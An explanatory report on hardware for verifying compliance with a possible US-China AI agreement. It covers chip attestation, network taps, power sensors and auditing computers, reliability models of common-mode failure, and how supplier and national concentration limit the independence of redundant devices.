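# How supplier and national concentration limits diversity in AI verification hardware

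## What is AI verification hardware, and why would it need different makers?

AI verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement on artificial intelligence are keeping to it. Most of what such an agreement might restrict happens inside data centres. Outsiders can see the buildings and their power lines but not the computing. Verification hardware is equipment that would supply evidence about that computing. It includes security features in AI chips, devices that copy data from network links, power meters, and separate computers that rerun samples of the work.

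Few firms make the parts for such equipment, and each government has reason to distrust firms under the other's control. Many proposals therefore combine several kinds of device, or devices from several makers, to prevent a single fault or dishonest maker from defeating them all. This works only if the devices fail independently, which is much less certain than it sounds.

### One agreement, two roles

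Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed an international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training. Suppose the two countries signed a similar agreement that capped the number of computing operations in any one training run. China then declares that a cluster of several thousand accelerators (chips specialised for training or running AI models) trained a model for three months without exceeding the cap. The United States wants to know whether the declaration is true.

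Here China is the Prover, the party whose AI computing is being checked, and the United States is the Verifier, the party that checks it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes both terms from computer security. The roles reverse when an American training run is checked, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) notes that some agreements put each state in both roles at once.

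Baker and colleagues break the Verifier's job into four claims to confirm. In the example they are:

- China trained the declared model in the way it declared.
- The model, its data and its code meet the rule, so the run did stay under the cap.
- The declared cluster did no other large job on the side.
- China has no large cluster that it failed to declare.

A scheme is roughly as strong as its weakest check, because a Prover who wants to cheat will pick the claim on which detection is least likely. The Verifier also can't ask to see everything, because model weights and training code are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, and China would refuse to hand them over. The hardware therefore has to reveal enough information to check the four claims and very little else.

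No such agreement exists, but the two governments set up a dialogue during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that they agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and to open a communication channel for incidents. The White House did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the dialogue would also include sharing testing methods.

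The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi favoured some minimal guardrails but had not gone into definitions (B.T., *Trump*, 2026). Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of these accounts mentions a limit on training runs or a way to check one.

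The technology is not ready either. Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but probably could after five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe would need narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres, plus a separate data centre that both sides had verified. Shih, Song and colleagues, a team of Chinese and Western researchers, sort the available methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based ones in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026. They write that the mechanisms "vary in maturity" and still need research and testing.

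### The devices and what they report

The basic security feature in an accelerator is secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. If the chip also holds a secret key that the Prover can neither read nor overwrite, that software can sign statements about what the chip has been running. These signed statements are called attestations. The small piece of hardware that holds the key is called the root of trust, because all the chip's other security claims depend on it. In the example, China's accelerators would sign certificates stating which code and data produced the declared model. A second feature, Confidential Computing, gives an encrypted model or dataset only to a program that both sides have examined in advance. The United States could then test the Chinese model without seeing its weights.

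Baker and colleagues report that NVIDIA, Huawei, Graphcore and Google have all built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, though they expect current versions to be hackable. The maker matters because the vendor decides which system software is approved in typical secure boot designs. A Verifier who distrusts the vendor therefore has to distrust the attestation too, unless the parties can give someone else the authority to approve software.

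A secure element is a separate tamper-resistant chip that stores keys and signs messages. Its signature shows only that a message came from a particular device and hasn't been altered since. Because the chip does nothing else, less can go wrong. Baker and colleagues describe a similar component, the hardware security module, as a region of a chip reserved for security functions. The security experts they interviewed often recommended these modules, but leading accelerators, including NVIDIA's, use a broader-purpose processor instead.

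A **network tap** copies or fingerprints the data passing along a link. It might sit between racks, between servers or possibly between individual accelerators, and log a random sample of the traffic. The Verifier then compares the sample with what the declared training run should have produced. Tapping every link would be hard, because the hardware that carries traffic between accelerators is often proprietary or in the same package as the chip. A tap placed further out captures less of the traffic. If the traffic is encrypted, the tap is useless unless the Prover shares the key.

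**Analog sensors** measure physical quantities such as power draw, temperature and electromagnetic emissions. An analyst can use power readings to estimate how much computing took place. If the declared run accounts for only two thirds of the cluster's electricity use, China would need to explain the rest. The Verifier can also look for a run that took suspiciously long, or for a pattern of power use that doesn't fit the declared work. All of these checks have a margin of error, so they can miss a small enough job. Putting a sensor on every accelerator would require millions of devices, while one per rack would be far cheaper but less precise.

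The Verifier can also use **auditing computers** to re-run randomly chosen segments of the declared training and check whether the results roughly match. Baker and colleagues call these machines "trusted clusters". The Verifier supplies and guards them, while the Prover controls what leaves the room, so that little more than a verdict gets out. Re-running alone is not conclusive, because a Prover may be able to fabricate records of a run that never took place, and detecting this takes further tests.

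The most direct way for these computers to repeat a Chinese training run is to use the same kind of accelerator that China used, but any hidden function in that accelerator may then affect the audit too. Baker and colleagues suggest that, as one of several checks, the Prover could convert its code to run on the Verifier's own hardware. Another option is to emulate the Prover's chip in software, but one of their interviewees put the overhead at around 10,000 times, which rules it out for anything but tiny samples.

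### Six layers, three of them hardware

Baker and colleagues group these devices and three human sources of evidence into six layers. Each layer is a set of similar methods that covers all four claims, so a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | Depends on | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Security features in AI chips | Hardware | Signed records from the accelerators | Severe security problems, including untrusted suppliers |
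| 2. Network taps | Hardware | Samples of traffic between chips | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| 3. Analog sensors, with re-running of work | Hardware | Power and other readings, repeated samples | Imprecise, with unsolved technical problems |
| 4. Whistleblower programmes | People | Reports from staff | Depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices |
| 5. Interviews of personnel | People | Slips and inconsistencies | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
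| 6. National intelligence | People, with cyber and signals intelligence | Whatever agencies can collect | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to check |

Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent", which is a fair description of how the hardware layers relate to the human ones. If someone forges a chip's signature, the engineers who helped could still report it. The human layers also protect the hardware, since tampering takes staff. One interviewee with experience of chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in a company would by default know about a change to an existing chip's design. This protection could weaken if AI takes over the work of many of the people who could talk, and verification would then have to rely more on the hardware.

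The claim looks weaker for the three hardware layers. They do observe different things, so a false signature doesn't affect the electricity meter. But both off-chip layers, the taps and the sensors, rely on secured computers to analyze their data and to test whether a declared model meets the rules. One fault in those computers could compromise both layers. Baker and colleagues also separate their layers by method, not by manufacturer, so a single supplier could provide all three hardware layers. They recognize that supply chains are a problem, and propose design disclosures, physical scans, supervised manufacturing and the dismantling of randomly chosen devices. These measures are ways to make a supplier trustworthy, but they don't make two suppliers independent of each other.

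### Accidental flaws and backdoors

A device can fail the Verifier in two ways. It may have an accidental flaw, which is a mistake in its design or manufacture, or a backdoor, which is a hidden function that someone put there on purpose.

The practical difference between an accidental flaw and a backdoor is who knows about it. Anyone who finds an accidental flaw can exploit it, and finding one doesn't always take a state's resources. Baker and colleagues cite several cases in which individual researchers with small budgets got around the security features of leading companies. Whoever plants a backdoor knows about it from the start and can design it to survive inspection. A government that discovers an accidental flaw and keeps it secret has much the same advantage, without the risk of planting a backdoor.

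The United States and China would each worry about backdoors in the other's devices. A Chinese accelerator might sign false records, and an American network tap might copy model weights or shut down a data centre on command. Each country is therefore most suspicious of the devices the other would prefer to use.

Repair is difficult in either case. Manufacturers can fix some weaknesses in firmware, the low-level software inside a device, but usually not those in the hardware itself. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million NVIDIA H100 accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. By one estimate, NVIDIA's data-centre shipments in 2023 alone came to about that many. The difficulty of repair is the practical reason to have a second, different device in place before anyone discovers a weakness in the first.

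### What "different makers" can mean

Diversity in verification hardware can mean at least three things. Two power meters on the Chinese cluster can illustrate the differences.

Using different brands for the meters gives little protection on its own, because rival brands do share suppliers, and both meters may contain the same measuring chip from the same factory.

Two meters might have different designs, made by separate teams that borrowed no circuits or code from each other. This is design diversity in the strict sense, and it is the natural defence against accidental flaws, because a mistake in one meter has no obvious way of getting into the other. It protects less well against backdoors, because two companies in the same country can design their meters separately and still both be told by their government to add one.

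The meters might instead belong to owners with opposed interests, one American and one Chinese. Neither government would plant a backdoor for the other's benefit, so matching readings would be hard to fake. But both meters could still share an accidental flaw if they descend from the same earlier design. In that case, having opposed owners would protect against deception better than against error.

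For taps and sensors, Baker and colleagues recommend that all parties use the same designs, which should be as simple as possible, open-source, vetted by both sides and perhaps developed jointly. This is reasonable because every extra design is another device that the Prover must search for spying functions, and intense scrutiny of one simple device may remove more flaws than a second device would catch. But any flaw that survives this scrutiny will be in every data centre covered by the agreement. For the auditing computers, Baker and colleagues instead suggest checking that several kinds of hardware give approximately consistent results.

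A verification scheme can rely on one device that everybody has inspected, several that check one another, or a mixture of the two. Using several devices with opposed owners would require China to have capable hardware of its own. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that China was placing few orders for NVIDIA's H200, the most advanced accelerator it can buy under licence, while it tries to build its own chip stack. He thought the Chinese effort was "probably many years behind".

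## How much does a second device add if both share a weakness?

Suppose the Verifier has two devices watching the Chinese cluster, and each misses one violation in a hundred. If they fail independently, both will miss only one in ten thousand, so adding the second device reduces missed violations a hundredfold. Engineers who design reactor shutdown systems and aircraft controls have done this calculation for decades, but they have learned to distrust it because a single cause can disable several redundant devices at once, which is called a common-mode failure.

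### The beta-factor model

In 1975, K. N. Fleming introduced a simple correction called the beta-factor model, which is perhaps still the most widely used, according to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. The model splits a device's failures into a fraction β, from causes that affect every device, and the remaining 1 − β, from causes specific to that device.

Let p be the probability that one device misses a violation. If an alarm from either device is enough for the Verifier to act, a violation gets through only when both miss it. That can happen because a shared cause blinds both, with probability βp, or because each happens to miss it for its own reasons. Together these give approximately:

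P(both miss) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.000081. The total is about 0.00108, nearly eleven times the figure for independent devices, even though nine in ten failures are unrelated.

| Devices | Probability that a violation gets through |
|---|---|
| One | 0.01 |
| Two, independent | 0.0001 |
| Two, β = 0.1 | 0.00108 |
| Three, β = 0.1 | 0.00100 |
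| Two, β = 0.05 | 0.00059 |
| Two with β = 0.1, plus a third that shares nothing with them | 0.00001 |

A third device of the same family barely helps, because the shared cause makes it fail too. However many such devices the Verifier adds, the probability can't fall below βp. Halving β with only two devices lowers it far more. If two power meters contain the same measuring chip, replacing that chip in one of them may help more than buying a third brand of meter that also contains it. A new supplier helps a lot only if it avoids the shared causes, as the last row shows.

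The Verifier might want alarms from two of three devices before accusing anyone, so that one faulty reading doesn't cause a diplomatic crisis. This rule raises the probability of a miss to about 0.00124. Rausand and Lundteigen point out that the shared term stays the same whatever the voting rule.

They also divide a shared cause into a root cause, such as a design error, and a coupling factor, the shared feature that exposes all the devices to it. Coupling factors include the same hardware, software, installation staff, procedures or location. For example, two otherwise unrelated meters are not independent if the same careless technician calibrated both.

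β is hard to estimate. Engineers use expert judgement, operating data or checklists. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has 37 questions and produces values between 1% and 10% for sensors, and between 0.5% and 5% for the logic that processes their signals. An older checklist, from 1987, gives values from 0.1% to 30%. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the IEC scores seem arbitrary and come without explanation.

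Fleming defined the beta-factor model for identical devices and assumed that a shared cause always disables all of them. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, also lists two alternatives in its risk handbook, the alpha-factor and multiple Greek letter models, which allow for causes that disable only some of the devices. The beta-factor model is better for deciding where to focus effort than for predicting a failure rate.

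### Twenty-seven programs for one job

None of this shows how large β is when separate teams design the devices. The best-known evidence comes from a software method called N-version programming. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately to the same specification fail independently. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the specification of a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, which differed between programs so that testing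 wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the resulting 27 programs, nine from Virginia and eighteen from Irvine, on one million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

The programs were good. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected by chance from their individual failure rates. Three or more programs failed on over half of those 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of them. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with a test statistic of about 100, well above the required 2.33.

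In their counts, an average pair of programs failed together on about 13 inputs in the million, so adding a second program cut failures by a factor of roughly 54. If the programs had failed independently, an average pair would have failed together less than once. In the beta-factor model, β was a little under 0.02, which is ordinary by the standards of IEC 61508 but was enough to remove most of the benefit that independence would have given.

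*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of the field, points out that voting systems made from three of the programs varied widely in reliability. On average they were about ten times as reliable as single programs, but some were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers once the computer rounds the numbers. More than one student remembered only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson found nothing in the specification that would explain the shared faults. In their first analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them.

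The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the programs were small, the testing was inadequate and the student programmers had not followed a proper development process. They also pointed to a later UCLA experiment with six programs, in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

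Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs were more reliable than any UCLA program with a published failure rate. They also argued that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They thought the 64-page UCLA specification had dictated so much of the design that the six programs were practically the same.

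The critics were right that students writing a few hundred lines of code are not an industrial team. But a NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, then tested the independence assumption on 20 programs from four universities. It used a method close to UCLA's and also rejected the assumption. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than a calculation based on independence would suggest, not that it doesn't work.

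### Hard inputs

Many of the coincident failures came from faults with no visible connection, sometimes in unrelated parts of the programs. Eckhardt and Lee had already offered an explanation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985): some inputs are harder than others for every programmer.

Let θ(x) be the share of all possible design teams whose program fails on input x. Two teams that work separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)², so on any one input their failures really are independent. But nobody knows which input will come next, and the figure that matters is the average over all of them:

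P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. The first term is how often both programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance can't be negative, so on average two such programs fail together at least that often. The two rates are equal only when every input is equally difficult, which hardly ever happens.

The same reasoning applies to violations. Suppose that nine violations in ten are so obvious that no device misses them, and that each device has a one-in-ten chance of missing any of the rest. A single device then misses 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of all violations, as before. Two devices both miss 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001 of them. This is ten times the 0.0001 expected if their misses were independent, and close to the earlier result for β = 0.1, even though the devices share no parts, code or staff.

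The two models differ on how much a third device helps, though. In the beta-factor calculation it made almost no difference. Here it lowers the probability from 0.001 to 0.0001, because each new device has another chance of catching even a hard violation. Which model is right depends on the source of the shared weakness. A third device is useless if all three contain the same faulty chip, but it is worth having if their designers merely found the same problem difficult.

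It may take many devices, however. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, a single program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and the goal is a majority vote that fails less than once in a billion. Five programs would be enough if their failures were independent, but it takes seventeen when some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee had to invent the distribution of difficulty because nobody had measured one. They also showed that on inputs where more than half of all teams would fail, adding programs makes the majority vote less reliable.

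### Deliberately different methods

Teams that are free to choose their own methods tend to struggle with the same inputs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, therefore considered teams that have to use different methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance replaces the variance, and it is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The pair then does better than it would if the two methods failed independently. For example, if A misses only violations that B always catches, the pair catches every violation.

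Using verification devices that measure different things is a natural way to try to avoid a shared weakness, but it may not work. For example, a small job on a single server may escape both a power meter and a network tap placed between servers. Signed records from the accelerators might complement the meter better than the tap does, because a small job is not obviously easier to leave out of them than a large one.

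Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could currently justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system. The one negative example they mention came from a rather contrived experiment with planted errors, and Knight and Leveson's data gave a positive correlation between the two universities' programs. Littlewood and colleagues still think that requiring teams to use different methods is usually better than leaving diversity to chance, provided the methods are equally good. But they describe cases with two-out-of-three voting in which three different methods do worse than one.

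A second device can also be so unreliable that its independence doesn't make up for it, but on the earlier numbers it would have to miss more than one violation in ten. If a fully independent second device missed one in ten, the pair would let through 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of violations, slightly fewer than a pair of related devices that each miss one in a hundred. An immature product from an unrelated maker could therefore be a better partner than a polished one from the same family, as long as it really is independent of the first device.

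### From programs to chips

Redundant hardware owes its good reputation mostly to protecting against wear. Two parts that age separately can fail at unrelated times, but *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led study, cautions that failures from design faults aren't automatically unrelated. Chips have design faults too, and designers write much of a modern chip as code before it is made. Littlewood and colleagues class hardware design faults with software faults because both cause a failure whenever the same circumstances recur.

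The theory carries over quite well to hardware. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) applies it to redundant devices by letting the chance of failure vary with the operating environment, and reaches the same conclusions about shared difficulty and forced diversity. Aircraft makers have acted on a similar view. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 but, like Airbus, used different processors.

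These numbers don't apply to AI accelerators. Nobody has built 27 versions of an accelerator to see how often they fail together, and the value of just under 0.02 comes from short programs written by students. Separately designed chips could easily do worse, because they may contain the same licensed block or come from the same foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (Liu and Ma, 2026) still describes common-cause failures as a challenge for digital controls in US nuclear plants, half a century after the first official guideline on modelling them.

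The Verifier could measure joint failures directly, but only by staging many violations. By Littlewood and colleagues' calculation, 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 times takes about 4,600 trials without a failure, and less than once in 10,000 takes about 46,000. Tests of this kind are feasible, and the protection software of Britain's Sizewell B reactor went through one, but they become impractical for much higher reliability. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the levels that life-critical systems need.

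Testing can also make two devices more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may reduce the diversity between them. In the earlier example, suppose engineers halve the failures particular to each device and leave the shared ones alone. Each device then misses 0.0055 of violations instead of 0.01, but β rises from 0.1 to 0.18, and the pair's miss rate falls only from 0.00108 to 0.00102.

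Language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people are again experimenting with many implementations of one specification, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes. A verification device could run several versions of its firmware for little money, while a second chip design would remain expensive. If one language model wrote all the versions, however, that model would be an obvious coupling factor, because its mistakes could appear in all of them.

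### When the Prover chooses the input

All of these calculations treat violations as if they arrived at random. Eckhardt and Lee explicitly assume that inputs come from a fixed distribution, and β or the variance is an average over it. This is reasonable for an aircraft, because nobody chooses the weather to make both flight computers fail, but a Prover who wants to cheat can search for conditions in which both devices fail.

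Littlewood and colleagues note that once two programs exist, the probability that both fail on a particular input is either 0 or 1. A joint failure rate of 0.001 means that both fail on one input in a thousand, weighted by how often each input occurs. A Prover who knows such an input can use it every time, so for that Prover β is effectively 1.

A shared weakness can defeat both devices even if it almost never appears in ordinary use. For example, two devices might both sign a false record when they receive one particular 128-bit number. Random testing would almost never produce that number, so an engineer would estimate β for this fault as zero. But if the Prover discovers the number, or planted the function that responds to it, the second device adds no protection.

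The Verifier therefore also needs s, the probability that the Prover knows a weakness common to both devices. A violation then goes undetected with a probability of about s + (1 − s) × 0.00108. Even if s is only 0.05, this probability is about 0.051, which is higher than for a single device with random failures, and halving β would hardly reduce it.

If the devices share no weakness, the Prover has to find one in each and make both work on the same violation. Suppose it has a 20% chance of succeeding against each device. If the two searches are independent, it has a 4% chance of defeating both. They probably aren't fully independent, because the same skilled people would run both with the same tools, so the true probability is between 4% and 20%. Even so, the second device forces a second search, which is its main benefit against an opponent.

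The Verifier can make the search harder by choosing at random, after the training run, which segments to re-run, so the Prover can't prepare for a known input. Sensor noise has a similar effect, because the Prover can't be certain that a trick that worked once will work again. Both help less against a flaw that the Prover can exploit on every segment or at every reading. They also help less if the Prover can get copies of the devices and practise in private, where a failed attempt has no consequences.

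A checklist for accidental failures, such as the one in IEC 61508, won't reveal much about s, because its questions cover physical design, analysis, human operators and the environment, with no category for deliberate attack. The Verifier would learn more from an inventory of the parts, code and factories that two devices share, because one successful search or one dishonest supplier could defeat both devices through any item on it.

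## Who makes the parts, and where do rival brands share a supplier?

An inventory of suppliers begins with market shares, because a Verifier can only combine devices that are on the market. A common summary of those shares is the effective number of suppliers, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. Four firms with a quarter of the market each give 4. Shares of 80%, 15% and 5% give 1/(0.64 + 0.0225 + 0.0025), or about 1.5, because the two small firms make little difference to what a typical buyer gets. The sum of squares is also the probability that two units picked at random come from the same firm, which is about two in three in the second example.

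The effective number understates a Verifier's choice in one respect, because a Verifier can choose its suppliers deliberately rather than at random. It can buy its second device from a firm with 3% of the market, and that device is as useful for comparing results as one from a firm with 30%. But the effective number can also overstate diversity, and by more, because firms that compete at one stage of production often buy from the same supplier at the stage before.

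### The accelerator supply chain

**Accelerator designers.** In the last quarter of 2025, NVIDIA supplied about 66% of the AI computing power that five large designers shipped, according to *Ranked*, a data graphic from Voronoi. Google supplied 22%, AMD and Amazon 5% each and Huawei 3%, for an effective number of about 2.1. The graphic measures computing power in NVIDIA H100 equivalents, based on each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, uses the same unit and gives most of its estimates a margin of error of about 1.5 times in either direction. If Google's figure were off by that much, the effective number would still be between 1.9 and 2.3.

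Later estimates of NVIDIA's share differ. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) puts it at about three-fifths of AI computing power in November 2026. 虎嗅网's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, puts it at about 90% of the accelerator market in August, which would lower the effective number to about 1.2. The two estimates probably count different things. Google and Amazon have built accelerators mainly for their own data centres, and these chips add to the world's computing power but may not count as sales.

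The number of AI chip brands may grow. Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that about 150 companies are developing more than 200 designs, and that OpenAI is developing one with Broadcom, an American chip company.

**Foundries.** TSMC, based in Taiwan, took 75% of the foundry market in the third quarter of 2026, up from 72% a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research. Samsung had 6% and SMIC, China's largest foundry, had 5%. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5% for the previous quarter. Zeng (2026), at the research firm IDC, forecasts 44% for the year, but IDC defines the industry more broadly, to include companies that make chips of their own design.

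TSMC's position is stronger in the newest generations of chip manufacturing, called advanced process nodes, which leading accelerators need. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of capacity at 5 nanometres and below, with a range of 85% to 95%. At a 90% share, the effective number of suppliers is about 1.2.

**Lithography machines** print circuit patterns onto silicon. Harack and colleagues note that the Dutch firm ASML is the only provider of the machines needed for cutting-edge chips. The effective number of suppliers is therefore 1.

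**High-bandwidth memory** consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix's share of this market at 50% in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung's at 33% and Micron's at 18%. The effective number of suppliers rose from 2.1 to 2.6 in a year, mostly because Samsung more than doubled its share.

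**Advanced packaging** joins the processor and its memory in one unit. Epoch AI reports that virtually all high-end accelerators use CoWoS, TSMC's packaging technology. It also reports that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced wafers. The rest of those wafers went into phones, computers and other products.

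**Design software** turns an engineer's description of a circuit into a layout that a foundry can manufacture. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts the combined share of Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens at over 85%. It estimates that Synopsys had about 44% of revenue in 2025, Cadence 29% and Siemens 13%, although the totals include licensed circuit blocks and testing hardware. The effective number of suppliers is about 3.3, the highest in the chain.

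That figure is misleading, because the three companies dominate different steps. Synopsys has 84–85% of synthesis, the step that converts code into logic gates, and more than 90% of the final timing checks. Siemens has more than 85% of the checks that compare the finished layout with the intended circuit and the foundry's rules. The effective number is about 1.4 for synthesis and no higher for either kind of check. Only the simulators that test a design before manufacture come from two evenly matched firms, Synopsys and Cadence, with an effective number of about 2.4. A chip designer and its rivals therefore often use all three suppliers rather than choosing one.

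This is unlikely to change soon. Kundojjala and colleagues report that the shares for most tools have been roughly stable for a decade. A company that changes its synthesis tool must repeat every later step, and more than 99% of customers renew their final-checking tools each year.

**Licensed cores and interface blocks** are ready-made circuitry that designers build into their own chips. According to the industry site SemiWiki, the top four vendors had 75% of this market in 2024, up from 72% a year earlier. Without their individual shares, the effective number is uncertain, but it would be about 7 if the four shares were equal and lower if they weren't. Arm is the best-known vendor of processor cores. It dominates a group of vendors whose revenue reached $1.4 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *EDA And IP Numbers Up Again, But Numbers Are More Nuanced*.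 Synopsys and Cadence are leading vendors of interface blocks, which carry data into and out of a chip, and either company may supply both a piece of the design and the software that checks it.

| Part | Leading suppliers and shares | Effective number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators, by computing power (Q4 2025) | NVIDIA 66%, Google 22%, AMD 5%, Amazon 5%, Huawei 3% | 2.1 | Voronoi |
| Foundries, all process nodes (Q3 2026) | TSMC 75%, Samsung 6%, SMIC 5%, UMC 4%, GlobalFoundries 3% | 1.7 | Counterpoint Research |
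| Foundries, 5 nm and below (2024–25) | TSMC about 90% | 1.2 | Epoch AI |
| Lithography machines for cutting-edge chips | ASML 100% | 1.0 | Harack and colleagues |
| High-bandwidth memory (Q2 2026) | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | 2.6 | Counterpoint Research |
| Packaging for high-end accelerators | TSMC, virtually all | About 1 | Epoch AI |
| Design software and related products (2025) | Synopsys 44%, Cadence 29%, Siemens 13% | 3.3 | Kundojjala and colleagues |
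| Synthesis tools alone | Synopsys 84–85% | 1.4 | Kundojjala and colleagues |
| Licensed cores and interface blocks (2024) | Top four vendors 75% | Unknown, at most about 7 | SemiWiki |

### Parts for the verification devices

Network taps, sensors and auditing computers also need other parts, which the research behind the table hardly covers. Epoch AI's component estimates exclude servers, networking equipment and optics. TrendForce mentions programmable chips and optical components only as reasons for foundries' growth. The main makers are well known, but without comparable shares, an effective number for any of these parts would be a guess.

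Infineon, STMicroelectronics and NXP are among the main makers of secure elements. Infineon and STMicroelectronics also make trusted platform modules, as does Nuvoton of Taiwan. These modules are standardised security chips that record which software a computer started with and sign the record. Kundojjala and colleagues list Infineon and STMicroelectronics among the companies that both design and manufacture chips, so at least part of their output doesn't depend on an outside foundry. Secure elements and trusted platform modules may therefore come from more varied sources than the accelerators they would help to check.

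Rival server brands probably share suppliers for their management controllers. These are small computers on a server's main board that let an operator restart the machine or replace its firmware remotely, even when the main processor is off. ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, is the leading maker, and many server brands use firmware from the American company AMI or from OpenBMC, an open-source project. Auditing computers from two different brands may therefore contain the same controller running related code. An attacker who takes over that controller may be able to alter the auditing computer.

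A network tap could use an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the buyer configures after delivery. Planting a backdoor in advance is harder in an FPGA because the manufacturer doesn't know what the chip will do. The largest makers are Altera and AMD, which entered the business by buying Xilinx in 2022. AMD also makes AI accelerators, so a tap built around an AMD FPGA would be a poor independent check on a cluster of AMD accelerators.

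Taps on fibre links also need optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals into light and back. Major suppliers of the finished modules include Innolight and Eoptolink of China and Coherent of the United States. But many modules contain a signal processor from one of two American companies, Broadcom or Marvell. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom also helps to design Google's accelerators, and Marvell helps to design Amazon's. A tap on a cluster of Google accelerators could therefore contain a chip from the company that helped to design them.

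Inspectors might also install cameras to watch a data centre continuously, as MIRI's *Summary* suggests. The two largest camera makers, Hikvision and Dahua, are Chinese, and the United States restricts both on security grounds. An American Verifier would buy another brand, but that brand's cameras may contain the same image sensor or processor.

The Verifier has more choice of foundry for many of these devices, because they don't need the newest process nodes. The nine largest foundries after TSMC have an effective number of about 5.9 by revenue, based on TrendForce's figures for the second quarter of 2026. They include companies from South Korea, China, Taiwan, the United States and Israel. This is only a rough guide, since some of Samsung's revenue comes from advanced chips and not every foundry can make every part. But TrendForce does link several of them to the relevant parts, reporting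 that UMC received more orders for server products such as FPGAs, and that Tower and GlobalFoundries made more of the small chips used in optical transceivers.

China's SMIC and HuaHong also make NOR flash, the memory where servers usually store firmware. An American-branded device could therefore contain a Chinese part in a sensitive place.

### Two American rivals, traced back

NVIDIA's Blackwell and AMD's MI350 are competing accelerators from unrelated American companies. A Verifier might run the same training segment on both and treat matching results as two independent confirmations.

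TSMC makes the processors for both Nvidia's Blackwell and AMD's MI350. Blackwell uses a process from TSMC's 5-nanometre family, and the MI350 uses a newer 3-nanometre process. TSMC also packages both with its CoWoS technology. For both processes, TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML makes.

AMD and NVIDIA may get their memory from different suppliers. The Asia Business Daily, a South Korean newspaper, describes Samsung as virtually the only supplier of one advanced type, 12-layer HBM3E, to AMD. SK Hynix has been NVIDIA's main supplier. But only three companies make HBM, so AMD's and NVIDIA's suppliers can easily overlap from one generation to the next.

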